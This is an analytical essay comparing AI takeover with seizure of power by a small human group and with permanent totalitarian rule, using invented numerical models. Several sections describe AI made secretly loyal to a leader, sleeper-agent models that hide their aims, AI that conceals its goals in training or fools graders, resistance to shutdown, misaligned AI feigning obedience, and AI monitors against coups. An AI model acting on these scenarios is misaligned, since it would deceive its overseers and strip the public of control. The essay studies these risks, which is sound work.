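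*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* bases these numbers on 1,084 of the 3,082 adults surveyed in six countries. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also excluded anyone whose answers to two separate questions implied that well over 100% of humanity deserved either an extremely happy life or unbearable pain forever.

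Wei Dai first objected to a much stranger result in the supplementary tables, where a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. Althaus explained that this table included nearly everyone, even careless respondents, and that the filtered figure was much lower. Wei Dai accepted the correction but thought that if the filter changed the Chinese results so much, Chinese participants had probably been less careful on average, and more careless answers might remain after filtering. He suggested using response times to estimate how careful each person had been.

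Harris answered that they hadn't recorded response times for individual questions, and that other ways of modeling carelessness would need assumptions she didn't accept. Her main defense was that random clicking would rarely produce a consistent endorsement. This defense is weaker for people who choose the far end of every scale, since they would meet all the conditions. The check on percentages should have caught many of them, and a stricter sample of 748 people gave similar though slightly less punitive results.

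The comparison between the two countries has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited their main American sample on Prolific and the Chinese sample on Positly, a different online platform. Of the Americans on Prolific, 39% were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of a separate American group on Positly. The Positly figure is much closer to the national one, so the survey may have missed many of the religious Americans whom Wei Dai had in mind. The gap of 6 percentage points may also fall within the margin of error, which would be about 7 points if each country supplied an equal share of the 1,084 people, or about 180.

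The survey removes a reason to think that this danger is specific to the West, but it can't establish that the danger is greater in China. In an autocracy the ruler's wish to punish matters far more than the public's, so a poll of ordinary people is more informative about an order in which they have some power. Wei Dai also fears that Western groups might found space colonies under their own rules, a concern that doesn't depend on the survey.

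### Averages and worst cases

Elias Au-Yeung suggested in a comment on Delaney's post that outcomes would vary more in an American-led future than in a Chinese-led one, which might make the worst outcomes more likely. An American-led future could still be better on average, as the following invented numbers show.

| Outcome | Value | Chance under American lead | Chance under Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|---|
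| Excellent | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Mediocre | 0.2 | 60% | 92% |
| Terrible | −1 | 10% | 3% |

The American-led order is worth 0.32 and the Chinese-led one about 0.20. But if the terrible outcome is worth −5, the American-led order is worth −0.08 and the Chinese-led one about 0.08. The ranking reverses once the terrible outcome is more than about 2.7 times as bad as the excellent one is good. People who agree about every probability can therefore prefer different orders because they disagree about how much suffering matters.

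It is far from certain, though, that the worst outcomes are more likely under American leadership. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to authoritarian ones and less than 3% to democracies. It also argues that an authoritarian state can become totalitarian fairly easily. If the chances of a terrible outcome in the table were swapped, the American-led order would be worth more however bad that outcome was.

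In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist challenged this favorable view of democracies by pointing to Indonesia's anti-communist purges of 1965–66. The purges killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, and Western powers, including the United States, encouraged them and provided intelligence. One of the essay's authors accepted that America bore substantial responsibility for this and other atrocities, but argued that democracies commit them by evading their own safeguards. American officials had to hide their actions, and the government later declassified the documents. Another participant warned that communists excuse their history in much the same way, by blaming leaders who betrayed communist principles.

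For someone who is neither American nor Chinese, the Indonesian case is probably more relevant than the death totals. America's safeguards protected Americans much better than they protected Indonesians, and a count that attributes deaths to the regime that did the killing would presumably assign most of the Indonesian deaths to Indonesia's government. The safeguards did eventually bring the facts to light, but after lock-in, a correction that came decades late would be no use.

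The way a system divides power also affects the worst cases. Suppose 1% of the people who might end up with power would use it to torture others on a vast scale. If one ruler controls everything, there is a 1% chance that the whole future is terrible. If a hundred independent leaders each control a hundredth of the future, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does this, but total disaster is almost certain to be avoided. The expected share of the future given over to torture is 1% in both cases, so whether dividing power is better on average depends on whether the other leaders would be able and willing to intervene.

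## Seizure of power by a small group compared with seizure by an AI

In a "human takeover", a person or small group uses obedient AI to gain control of a country or the world. Even if the United States or China built AI that obeys its makers, a president, a group of generals or a few executives at an AI company could turn it against their own country's institutions and become rulers nobody chose. If that country led the world in AI, they might then control everyone else.

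Davidson thinks a human takeover could easily be worse than an AI takeover, even though the ruler would be human.

### A coup with few accomplices

Taking over a country has always required many people. Soldiers have to follow illegal orders, civil servants have to keep the government running, and most other people have to go on working. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. The 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI removes this protection by replacing the people who might refuse.

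A head of state could demand that military robots and government AI systems put his commands ahead of the law. Armies might deploy such systems in a hurry to keep up with foreign rivals. Strikes would then achieve little, because the ruler could replace the strikers with machines. He could later replace his human supporters too.

Loyalty could also be secret. If AI systems had taken over most of the research at an AI company, its head could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would build the same loyalty into its successor. Eventually the army might buy the systems without knowing about this loyalty. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Even careful testing might miss a secret loyalty if the company was far ahead of its inspectors.

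Either plan is easier if only a few people can use the best systems. They alone would have the equivalent of millions of experts to help with weapons design, hacking, propaganda and finding loopholes in the constitution. They might not need most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. A commenter on the report worried as much about hackers as about leaders, because someone who secretly altered the training code could gain the same loyal AI workforce.

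*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, treats both control by AI and control by a few unelected people as bad outcomes, even if everyone is materially well off. It doesn't rank the two.

### Whether training makes AI more decent than people

Davidson starts with ordinary people and ordinary AI systems, before anyone has seized power, and expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. Evolution favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and people often still benefit from doing so. Society punishes some bad behavior, but nobody can read a person's thoughts or watch them all day. Developers can monitor an AI constantly during training and choose what to reward. A model first learns from human writing that includes plenty of cruelty, but developers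 then put great effort into rewarding it for being helpful, honest and kind.

An AI could hide what it wanted during training, a problem Carlsmith also raised. A commenter replied to Davidson that even a paperclip maximizer would be as nice as possible until it had a chance to take over. Davidson hopes that developers can gradually move from supervising human-level systems to superhuman ones, but another commenter thought it unlikely that anyone could detect selfishness in a superhuman AI.

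The comparison may also be unfair to people, who face temptations that AI systems don't. A commenter on Davidson's post quoted a study in which GPT-3.5 played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. The model, which had no use for the winnings, cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

Davidson worries that training in kindness will be only a small part of the total because so much training will use automatically graded tasks. He expects the amount to depend on the job. Models for counseling or teaching might get a lot, while models for engineering, logistics or AI research might get very little. An AI that runs factories or designs other AI systems is probably better placed to seize power than one that counsels people, so the AI systems most able to take over may be less kind than average.

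Another commenter thought Davidson's view would be right if developers used only human text and a little feedback, but wrong if they relied heavily on rewarding results. The commenter expected the latter, and thought it would make an AI both more likely to take over and worse if it did. Someone else replied that an AI's values depend mainly on its training data, which developers would still control. But in August 2026, when Greenblatt told Patel how laboratories were likely to improve their models, he talked mostly about tasks with checkable results.

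### How selection can reverse the ranking

Even if the average AI is more decent than the average person, AI systems that seize power may not be more decent than people who do. People who take over a country are probably worse than average, and so are AI systems that take over the world. Davidson points out that this selection effect could be larger for AI, because we know much less about what future AI systems will value.

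Suppose we could measure decency as a number, with the average person at 0 and the average AI at 1. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for people and 2 for AI systems. If everyone below −1 would seize power given the chance, that would include about 16% of each group. The people below −1 would average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.1. So AI systems would be more decent on average, but those that seized power would be worse on average than the people who did, because AI scores vary more widely.

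Davidson presents a graph of this kind but says it isn't quite the right way to think about it. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect laws, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they would do with the world. An AI that cared deeply about human welfare might take over to improve it, and a selfish person might never consider a coup.

So suppose that people and AI systems also have a score for restraint, and that only those more than one spread below their group's average seize power. This is again 16% of each group, and their restraint is on average 1.525 spreads below normal. Their average decency is the group's average minus 1.525 × (the spread of decency) × (the correlation between decency and restraint). With a correlation of 0.8 for people and 0.3 for AI systems, this gives

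people: 0 − 1.525 × 1 × 0.8 ≈ −1.2

AI systems: 1 − 1.525 × 2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.1.

The AI systems that take over are now better than the people who do. The result for other correlations is as follows.

| Correlation between decency and restraint | Average decency of people who seize power | Average decency of AI systems that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
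| 0.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 |

The correlation between decency and restraint matters twice as much for AI as for people, because the spread is twice as large for AI. If the correlation for AI is below about 0.33, AI comes out ahead even if the two traits are unrelated in people. If it is above about 0.83, people come out ahead even if the traits are perfectly correlated in people.

These numbers are invented, and the most important one may be the 1 for the average AI. One commenter thought an AI capable of taking over would probably have close to random goals, so we would learn little more about them if it seized power. Someone who agrees might put the average AI at −3, and AI would then score below humans at every correlation in the table. Selection can reverse the ranking only for people who share some of Davidson's optimism about training.

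### Evidence about the correlations

The best evidence about people comes from research on the "dark tetrad" of personality traits, which are Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) reports that these traits tend to occur together and that people with them tend to be less altruistic and honest. They may also be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, since Machiavellianism and narcissism often involve an obsession with power.

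It is hard to derive a numerical estimate from this research. Historians may look harder for signs of bad character in leaders who did great harm. Many studies of psychopaths use prison inmates, so they could miss those with enough self-control to avoid prison, who may be more dangerous. Althaus and Baumann also name some rulers who governed fairly well in autocratic systems, including Marcus Aurelius, Juan Carlos I of Spain and Mikhail Gorbachev. But Marcus Aurelius and Juan Carlos owed their positions to the rulers before them, and Gorbachev rose through his party, so these examples are weak evidence about people who seize power by force.

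The human correlation is probably lower than 0.8, because people can seize power for many reasons. In a story in *AI-enabled coups*, an official who runs an American superintelligence project makes its systems secretly loyal to himself because he fears what the Pentagon will do with them. He later has robots surround the White House when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. But good intentions don't guarantee a good character, and *What is malevolence?* notes that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions.

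Who gets the chance to take over also depends on how well developers protect their AI. One commenter on Davidson's post imagined a company that barred its models from AI research for safety reasons but failed to stop someone from stealing them. The thief would have to be able and willing to break into a large company or the US government, and the commenter expected a typical thief to be worse than a typical AI that took over. With good security, a much better group of people would probably be in control.

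There is less evidence about AI. Davidson thinks an AI takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it and shut it down. Corrigibility may be unusually hard to train, because being shut down would interfere with almost any goal. If so, developers could fail to make the AI corrigible and still give it fairly good values. But they would use similar methods to train corrigibility and values, and a mistake such as rewarding the AI for fooling its graders could easily spoil both. Davidson accepts that a takeover would be some evidence of bad values.

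Researchers already build models with deliberate faults to study them. They could train one to seize power in simulations and test whether it also became crueler or less honest. The test would be imperfect, because a fault they introduce on purpose may differ from one that training produces by accident.

Another reply suggested looking at cases where alignment narrowly fails, because those are the ones that more safety work could have changed. An AI that takes over in such a case is more likely to have kept some human values than one from a world where alignment was hopeless.

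### Sadism and revenge

Average decency may matter less than the worst cases. A misaligned AI might kill everyone because they were in its way, but it would have no obvious reason to make them suffer, whereas people sometimes enjoy cruelty. After some of his officers tried to kill him in 1944, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered victims' families to watch.

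Althaus and Baumann warn that advanced technology could let a sadistic ruler cause far more suffering. If such a ruler controlled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain them. This is an "s-risk", a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

Even a small chance that a sadist seizes power could decide the comparison. Suppose an AI takeover leaves a future worth 0, most human takeovers leave one worth 0.3, and a takeover by a sadist leaves one worth −10. A human takeover is then better on average only if fewer than about 3% of the people who seize power are sadists. If the sadist's future is worth only −1, the limit is 23%.

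A commenter on Davidson's post thought a dictator's cruelty would mostly be local, because even people with terrible aims rarely have strong preferences about distant galaxies. The places the dictator could see might be awful while most of the universe was pretty good. Another commenter disagreed, saying that many people have ugly beliefs about how everyone ought to live. The second commenter added that a ruler who cared only about power might keep people from settling distant galaxies and send machines to store the energy there for himself.

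Davidson adds that a ruler who had already won would have less to gain from cruelty, much as Delaney argued about repression. But this argument doesn't apply to rulers who enjoy cruelty or want revenge.

Althaus and Baumann worry that AI could also pick up a malevolent person's willingness to make threats and carry them out. An AI that threatened to torture people to get its way could cause terrible suffering without enjoying it. Still, most goals give an AI no reason to hurt people once it has won, so extreme suffering seems more likely under a human usurper than under a misaligned AI.

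### Whether a human ruler would keep people alive

An AI takeover may be much deadlier for people alive now than a human takeover. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of them on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. A commenter argued that a human takeover should be far less likely to cause extinction because hardly any competent person wants it.

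Someone replied that every dictator so far has needed other people. They argued that Hitler had to protect his inner circle because he needed its help, and that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines. The first commenter thought that even cruel rulers want something from other people, such as love, admiration or fear, and would not be satisfied with an imitation. The other expected AI companions to be funnier, more attractive and more interesting than people, so an uncaring ruler might prefer them.

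This disagreement is partly about human psychology, which nobody has been able to test under these conditions. But the first commenter also thought even a horrible human dictatorship would be much better than extinction, because the survivors would have some chance of a better future. The second commenter saw little moral difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone.

### Competence and advice

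Davidson considers competence "a very big deal". A human ruler might make a threat and then feel bound to carry it out, or fail to control a technology that lets a small group destroy civilization. He expects any AI that managed to seize power to be smart enough to avoid such mistakes.

But a person who takes over the world with AI would presumably have a superintelligence to advise them. Davidson acknowledges that someone who followed its advice could do equally well. His argument therefore depends on rulers ignoring good advice, as narcissists might often do. Althaus and Baumann cite evidence that people with dark traits, particularly psychopathy, take extreme risks. They worry that such people would skip precautions while developing AI, so a reckless human ruler might also lose control to a misaligned AI.

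### How readers responded

Several readers found Davidson's argument persuasive, and one had started muttering "Claude for President" when frustrated with the government. Another reader expected human and AI takeovers to have about the same range of outcomes.

A former researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing extreme suffering, said people there had often discussed whether a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover. "Various of us" had concluded that it probably would be, on average, though the researcher did not present this as the center's official view. After reading Davidson's arguments, the researcher still thought a human takeover was preferable, but with significant uncertainty.

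Other readers also preferred a human ruler because people can die or change their minds. Davidson's defenders argued that AI could help a ruler become immortal and avoid assassination.

### When a coup happens first

*AI-enabled coups* claims that preventing human takeovers would be worthwhile even if they were only a tenth as bad as AI takeovers, because so few people work on it. A commenter on the paper drew the opposite conclusion, assuming that a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value, that an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and that a coup would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Under those assumptions, a coup would be an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover would otherwise be above 10%.

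This assumes that a successful coup is equally likely whether or not the AI is aligned. Another commenter explained that it probably isn't, because people who use AI to stage a coup have to trust it with enormous power. They also can't ask many others to supervise it, since most people would oppose the plan. A misaligned AI could keep that power for itself. If the AI hands power to the plotters instead, it is probably aligned, so an AI takeover was never very likely.

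Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 30% overall but only 5% in cases where the AI would hand power to the plotters. The coup then destroys 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 5%. The commenter's argument is also weaker if a close international race continues after the coup. And a misaligned AI might let the plotters believe they were in charge for as long as it found them useful, in which case the apparent human takeover would be an AI takeover in progress.

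### Obedient AI and AI with its own values

An AI that always obeys its operator would help with a coup if ordered to. An AI with strong values of its own might refuse, but if developers got those values wrong, it might seize power for itself. Developers who try to prevent one kind of takeover could therefore make the other more likely.

Greenblatt and Patel discussed a version of this choice. Patel worried that Anthropic trains its model Claude to put the good of society ahead of the user's interests. Greenblatt said OpenAI's public approach is closer to having the AI follow its operator's wishes within limits. He prefers AI systems that represent users much as lawyers represent clients. Some people at Anthropic think it is easier to train an AI to be virtuous in general, but Greenblatt was skeptical and didn't think experiments had confirmed this.

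*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that an AI's good character won't be enough to stop a coup. An AI working in a classified military setting sees very little of the outside world, so it may not know that its task is part of a coup. Armies will also want systems that follow predictable rules. The essay instead proposes giving legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens powerful AI of their own to monitor the government. An AI monitor can read far more documents than a person can, and it is safer to show it secrets because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. It also needs much less freedom to act than an AI that decides for itself when to resist the people in charge.

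## Permanent rule by a regime compared with permanent rule by a misaligned AI

If such monitors failed and a small group took power, people might still outlive its rule, as many outlived Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Some of Davidson's readers preferred a human ruler to an AI because people die and change their minds, but the AI that put a ruler in power might also keep him there.

On a scope-sensitive view, how long a tyranny lasts can matter more than how bad it is. Ten thousand years of tyranny followed by 100 million good years would spoil about 0.01% of the total, though it would be horrible for everyone who lived through it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls a dystopia a "dark age" if all of humanity's chances remain open when it ends. A dystopia that shuts off nearly all of those chances is an existential catastrophe, even if it doesn't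 last forever. For example, a tyranny that continued until an asteroid destroyed humanity would count as one.

### What has ended tyrannies

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world had been lucky. He had summarized their history on the economics site Econlib (2005). Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before losing a world war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets.

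He thought the answer depended mostly on succession. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it about as strongly as the last. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn about them or it will fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn tends to weaken their faith.

A participant in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* offered another explanation, that dictators remove anyone as ruthless as themselves, so only milder people are left to succeed them. North Korea might be an exception because a dictator can trust his own son enough to raise him to be brutal. Another participant doubted that passing power down a family selects for effective brutality.

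Succession is only one of the ways tyrannies have ended or softened. AI could interfere with all of them, though it would need very different capabilities for each.

| What has ended or softened tyrannies | How AI could remove it | Capability required |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | The ruler stops aging, or AI keeps carrying out his wishes | Major advances in medicine, or faithful application of his wishes to new cases |
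| Succession fights | AI screens the candidates and enforces the ruler's choice | Reliable detection of insincere belief, and control of the armed forces |
| Defection by generals and officials | Machines take over the jobs of people who might defect | Military and administrative skill, with dependable obedience |
| Revolt | AI identifies organizers early and robots disperse crowds | Surveillance of nearly all communication, and enough robots to police a country |
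| Economic failure | AI plans production and does the work | Competence at nearly every job, including planning |
| Foreign pressure | The regime overpowers every other country | A decisive strategic advantage |
| Changed beliefs | AI controls what people learn, or enforces the doctrine whatever they believe | Very effective persuasion, or enforcement that needs no human support |

Mass surveillance is probably the easiest of these, and it doesn't require superintelligence. But surveillance alone doesn't guarantee permanent rule. Ord points out that the internet and encrypted messages also help rebels, so the balance of power could shift toward either side.

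Preventing defection requires much more skilled AI. In *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, Shih, Zhang and Liu model dictators who must tolerate threatening lieutenants because those lieutenants are good at getting the regime through crises. An obedient AI general would end this dilemma by providing the same skill without the threat.

If machines could do almost any job and reliably obeyed, a ruler would have little to fear from strikes, mutinies or a shortage of competent officials. However, the regime would then depend on the machines' obedience, and if that failed, all of these dangers would return at once.

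Caplan regarded independent countries as a safeguard and feared that a single world government would replace them. He guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries never fell, and at 25% if it fell to one. Cheap genetic screening for personality would lower his estimate to 3% if parents could use it freely, and raise it to 10% if governments regulated it extensively, because a government might use it to produce a docile population.

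Caplan didn't claim that anyone could know these numbers. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower, but it describes his 5% as the chance of perpetual totalitarianism. His estimate only required totalitarianism to last a thousand years, which is a far weaker condition, so some of the disagreement may be about what he was estimating.

His view is also a problem for anyone who wants a strong international authority to prevent AI takeover. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan warned that creating a world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism. A commenter on his earlier post had argued that a world government would at least have no foreign enemies, which despots often use to justify extraordinary powers. 80,000 Hours thinks more global unity might help with catastrophic risks but isn't sure how to weigh this against the danger of tyranny.

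Even a very secure regime might not be permanent. Suppose AI cut a regime's chance of falling to 1% per century. The regime would last 10,000 years on average but have almost no chance of lasting a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to cut the risk to about 0.007% per century. Better police and longer-lived dictators may not reduce the risk that much.

### How a goal could last for millions of years

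*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that it would be technically feasible for an institution run by advanced AI to preserve detailed goals exactly and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The founders would need to record their goals in a form that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. They could write a constitution, but it would leave gaps that later officials may fill with their own opinions. They could also store an AI that understood what they meant. If brain emulation (a working digital model of a particular person's brain) becomes possible, they could store copies of themselves for the institution to consult about new cases.

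Digital records don't fade as oral traditions do, because a machine can compare copies and repair mistakes. Suppose each copy of a bit, a single stored 0 or 1, has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and that a machine checks all the copies annually and restores whatever most of them show. With three copies, an error survives only if at least two flip, which has a chance of about

3 × (10^−6)^2 = 3 × 10^−12.

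A record of 10^16 bits, about 1,250 terabytes, would still suffer some 30,000 errors a year. With eleven copies, six have to flip, and the chance for each bit falls to about

462 × (10^−6)^6 ≈ 5 × 10^−34.

The whole record would then have about a one in 200 million chance of containing even one error after a billion years.

A perfect record has no effect unless somebody acts on it. In the past, officials and soldiers did so, but they grew old, had doubts and trained successors with slightly different views. AI systems could do their work instead. Other systems could regularly compare each one with a stored original, test how it handles difficult cases, and replace it with a fresh copy if its behavior had drifted. If the institution kept its archives and machines in many places, a local disaster wouldn't destroy it.

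Technical stability isn't enough while rival powers remain, because the regime would also have to be strong enough that no outsider could overthrow it. *Stable totalitarianism* makes a similar point about the regime's early years, when it would face serious technical challenges as well as resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. The same work argues that the whole path is unlikely because several unlikely steps would all have to succeed.

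If the founders' AI misunderstood them from the start, error correction would preserve the misunderstanding. The calculation above also assumes that copies fail independently, but a bad software update could damage them all in the same way. Even an AI that understood the founders correctly might reach a situation in which their wishes had no clear meaning. For example, a doctrine about workers and owners doesn't determine how many votes a digital mind should have if it can copy itself a million times. Further in the future, the institution could lose to a powerful alien civilization or run out of usable energy.

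A misaligned AI could use the same methods to preserve its goals. Those goals might conflict or be unstable at first, but once they settled, it would usually have reason to protect them. Unlike human founders, it wouldn't have to pass its goals to a separate enforcer, but it would face its own alignment problem if it built a smarter successor.

Human founders have to solve alignment before they can make their rule permanent this way. If they fail, the attempt may put a misaligned AI in charge of everything they built. So the harder alignment is, the less likely a permanent human regime becomes, and the more likely people who try to create one are to lose control.

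### Where the two kinds of rule differ

People are more likely to survive under a permanent regime than under a misaligned AI. The Khmer Rouge had the highest per-capita death rate of any totalitarian regime, but Caplan notes that 75% of Cambodia's population was still alive after three years of its rule. Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to kill about half of humanity on average. But the Khmer Rouge needed people to grow rice. A regime with enough robots would not need them, so Cambodia is only modest evidence about how many people such a regime would spare.

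If people survive, they may still be able to think about how they ought to live without being able to act on their conclusions. An AI that left humanity a small reserve and ignored it might allow completely free debate there. The people there could become very wise and still have no influence over the rest of the universe. Under a human regime, only the ruler's change of mind could affect everything. Ordinary citizens might be worse off than people in the reserve, because the ruler would have reason to control what citizens read and perhaps even how their children's minds developed.

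A human ruler's opinions can also change for reasons other than argument, such as a friendship, an illness or a grandchild. A misaligned AI might understand every human argument and still have no reason to change its goals, since it would already know, for example, that the paperclips it wants to make are worthless to people. But a human ruler who could be persuaded in principle might never meet anyone willing to disagree with him.

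Dictators who fear for their lives often choose loyal subordinates over competent ones, and then learn too late that a policy has failed. An obedient AI could warn a ruler that a harvest was going to fail without fearing punishment. A misaligned AI would also seek accurate information about anything that affected its goals. But neither the regime nor the misaligned AI would necessarily treat human misery as a mistake to correct. The regime might have caused it deliberately, for example by abolishing private friendship, and the AI might be indifferent to it.

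Competition between countries lets people compare them and notice mistakes. Caplan argues that separate governments make it easier to learn which policies work, and that each government has to treat people reasonably well or they will leave and take their money with them. A single world regime would have neither advantage. Its AI could still run small experiments, but the ruler would decide what counted as success.

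Extreme suffering is probably more likely under a human regime because, as in any human takeover, the rulers may act out of sadism or revenge. The history of totalitarianism suggests another reason. According to *The Totalitarian Threat*, twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians, and only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to keep power. Most of it was meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants, which a ruler whose power was completely secure could still want to do.

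Better technology might let such a ruler change people painlessly, which would reduce their suffering but leave fewer people who wanted anything different. Digital minds would be especially vulnerable. 80,000 Hours points out that rulers of simulated beings could undo even a successful revolt by resetting the simulation to a point before they lost control. Caplan wondered whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. Anyone who thinks it would be should give such a future a negative value, and might prefer an indifferent AI that killed everyone.

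### An honest adviser and a frozen doctrine

The chance of later reform can be most of what makes a bad regime preferable to a misaligned AI. Suppose a regime that never changes leaves a future worth 0.1, and one that reforms leaves a future worth 1. If the chance of reform is *h*, the expected value is

0.1(1 − *h*) + *h*.

An obedient superintelligence could raise *h* considerably. A ruler might ask it what he would regret after a thousand years of further thought, or how his subjects would answer if they weren't afraid. The AI would have no career or family to protect, so it could be more candid than human advisers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the ruler asks, a 60% chance that the AI answers honestly, and a 50% chance that he acts on the answer. Then *h* is 0.15, and the regime's future is worth about 0.24 instead of 0.1. There would be further chances if later rulers asked, or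 if the same ruler asked again when his mood had changed.

None of these probabilities has to be high. A ruler who thinks he already knows the truth may never ask the AI. The AI may have learned during training that agreement earns approval. And honest advice could make things worse if the ruler wants to know how to punish his enemies more effectively.

Some regimes would also guard against their own leaders' doubts. Party officials who regarded Gorbachev as a disaster might build AI that rejected any order contrary to the party's doctrine, whoever gave it. Then *h* would be close to zero even if every later ruler wanted reform. The AI would work as its developers intended, so it wouldn't count as misaligned. But people born a thousand years later would live under a machine whose aims nobody alive had chosen or could change. For them, it would differ from a misaligned AI only in what the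 doctrine required, which might be better or much worse than maximizing the number of paperclips.

A founder who wanted stability without this result could lock in a procedure for amending the doctrine rather than the doctrine itself. But opponents could also exploit any way of amending the doctrine, so a frightened regime is likely to allow few.

It is also too strong to assume that a misaligned AI would leave no hope. It might be unsure what it wanted, or its goals might include some concern for what people would choose. The chance of either seems smaller than the chance of a human ruler changing his mind, but it could still exceed the chance of reform in a regime that had permanently fixed its doctrine.

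### Whether values can decay while people wait

All of this depends on people coming to want better things if they have more time. Wei Dai doubts that they reliably will. Some people hope for a "Long Reflection", a period when humanity could build superintelligence but waits until it has thought carefully about its values and made the technology safe. Dai fears that something like China's Cultural Revolution, in which Mao's young followers persecuted teachers, officials and anyone they considered disloyal, could happen during that period.

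Such movements have tended to fade, after which moral change has returned to its long-term trend. But Wei Dai worries that other technologies, which would keep advancing even if people held back superintelligence, could stop the next movement from fading. The person he was debating added that a society caught up in such a movement might also build AGI unwisely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that building superintelligence now carries a 30% chance of an AI takeover, and that a century of preparation would cut this to 5%. Suppose each decade of waiting also carries a 1% chance of permanently corrupting people's values. If either disaster leaves a future worth 0 and any other future is worth 1, building now has an expected value of 0.7. Waiting a century raises this to 0.99^10 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Waiting 500 years lowers it to about 0.57, because the risk of corruption keeps accumulating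 after the safety work is done. Under these assumptions, waiting more than about 300 years is worse than building now.

Wei Dai still thought the Long Reflection might be worth pursuing, because he was pessimistic about more direct ways to build an aligned AGI. The other participant found the worry plausible but doubted that humanity would hold back for so long. If Wei Dai is right about values, there is also less reason for hope about a permanent human regime, because even if its subjects survived for ten thousand years and got a chance to choose something else, they might no longer want to.

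### When people rule only in name

A government can also lose control to AI without a coup or an AI system turning against it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen even if each AI system does the task its users gave it.

Rulers have had a reason to educate people and grant them rights because states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI does most of the work, almost any government could fund itself by taxing AI profits, as some already do with oil revenue, and use machines for policing and administration.

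Officials would hand over more and more decisions to AI because it was faster and cheaper, and because countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't. Politicians might still pass laws, but AI would recommend, draft and interpret them. Elections could continue but have very little effect. Even a dictator might only be choosing between options that AI had prepared, for reasons he couldn't understand.

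Fixing one part of the problem can worsen another. If a government replaced lost wages with generous payments, citizens would be comfortable, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people remain rich but lose influence, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could satisfy satiable values, but on a scope-sensitive view it could be almost as bad as an AI takeover, because most of the economy might serve purposes that matter to no one.

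People could probably reverse the process early on, since no AI would be trying to stop them. It stays reversible as long as a government could replace its AI systems and still run the country. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking warning signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of laws. But a government that noticed these signs might still refuse to act if its rivals kept going.

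This conflicts with Caplan's advice. He wants many competing governments because competition makes permanent tyranny less likely, but it also pushes governments to replace people with AI. A world regime with no rivals could keep slower human officials in charge, but it would be under no pressure to listen to anyone else.

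## Rival developers' safety practices and the risk of misalignment

A regime can make its rule permanent only if its AI goes on obeying it. Suppose a Chinese company builds the first superintelligence, and the system follows the Communist Party's orders for two years while it takes over running power stations, factories and the army, then stops obeying. A misaligned AI would then be in control, even though the outcome had looked like a Chinese victory for those two years.

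The less careful a rival's developers are, the closer the expected value of its victory comes to *a*, the value of a future under a misaligned AI. With *r* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.1, a 40% chance that the AI isn't really obedient cuts the expected value of a Chinese victory from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4. American developers could make the same mistake, so the comparison depends on whether Chinese developers are more likely to make it.

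Rival developers might be more likely to build misaligned AI, for different reasons. They may put less effort or skill into alignment, or have less time before a competitor catches up. Or their government may be less able or willing to stop a project that is going wrong. People who say that a Chinese lead is less safe often don't specify which of these reasons they mean.

### How careful the developers are

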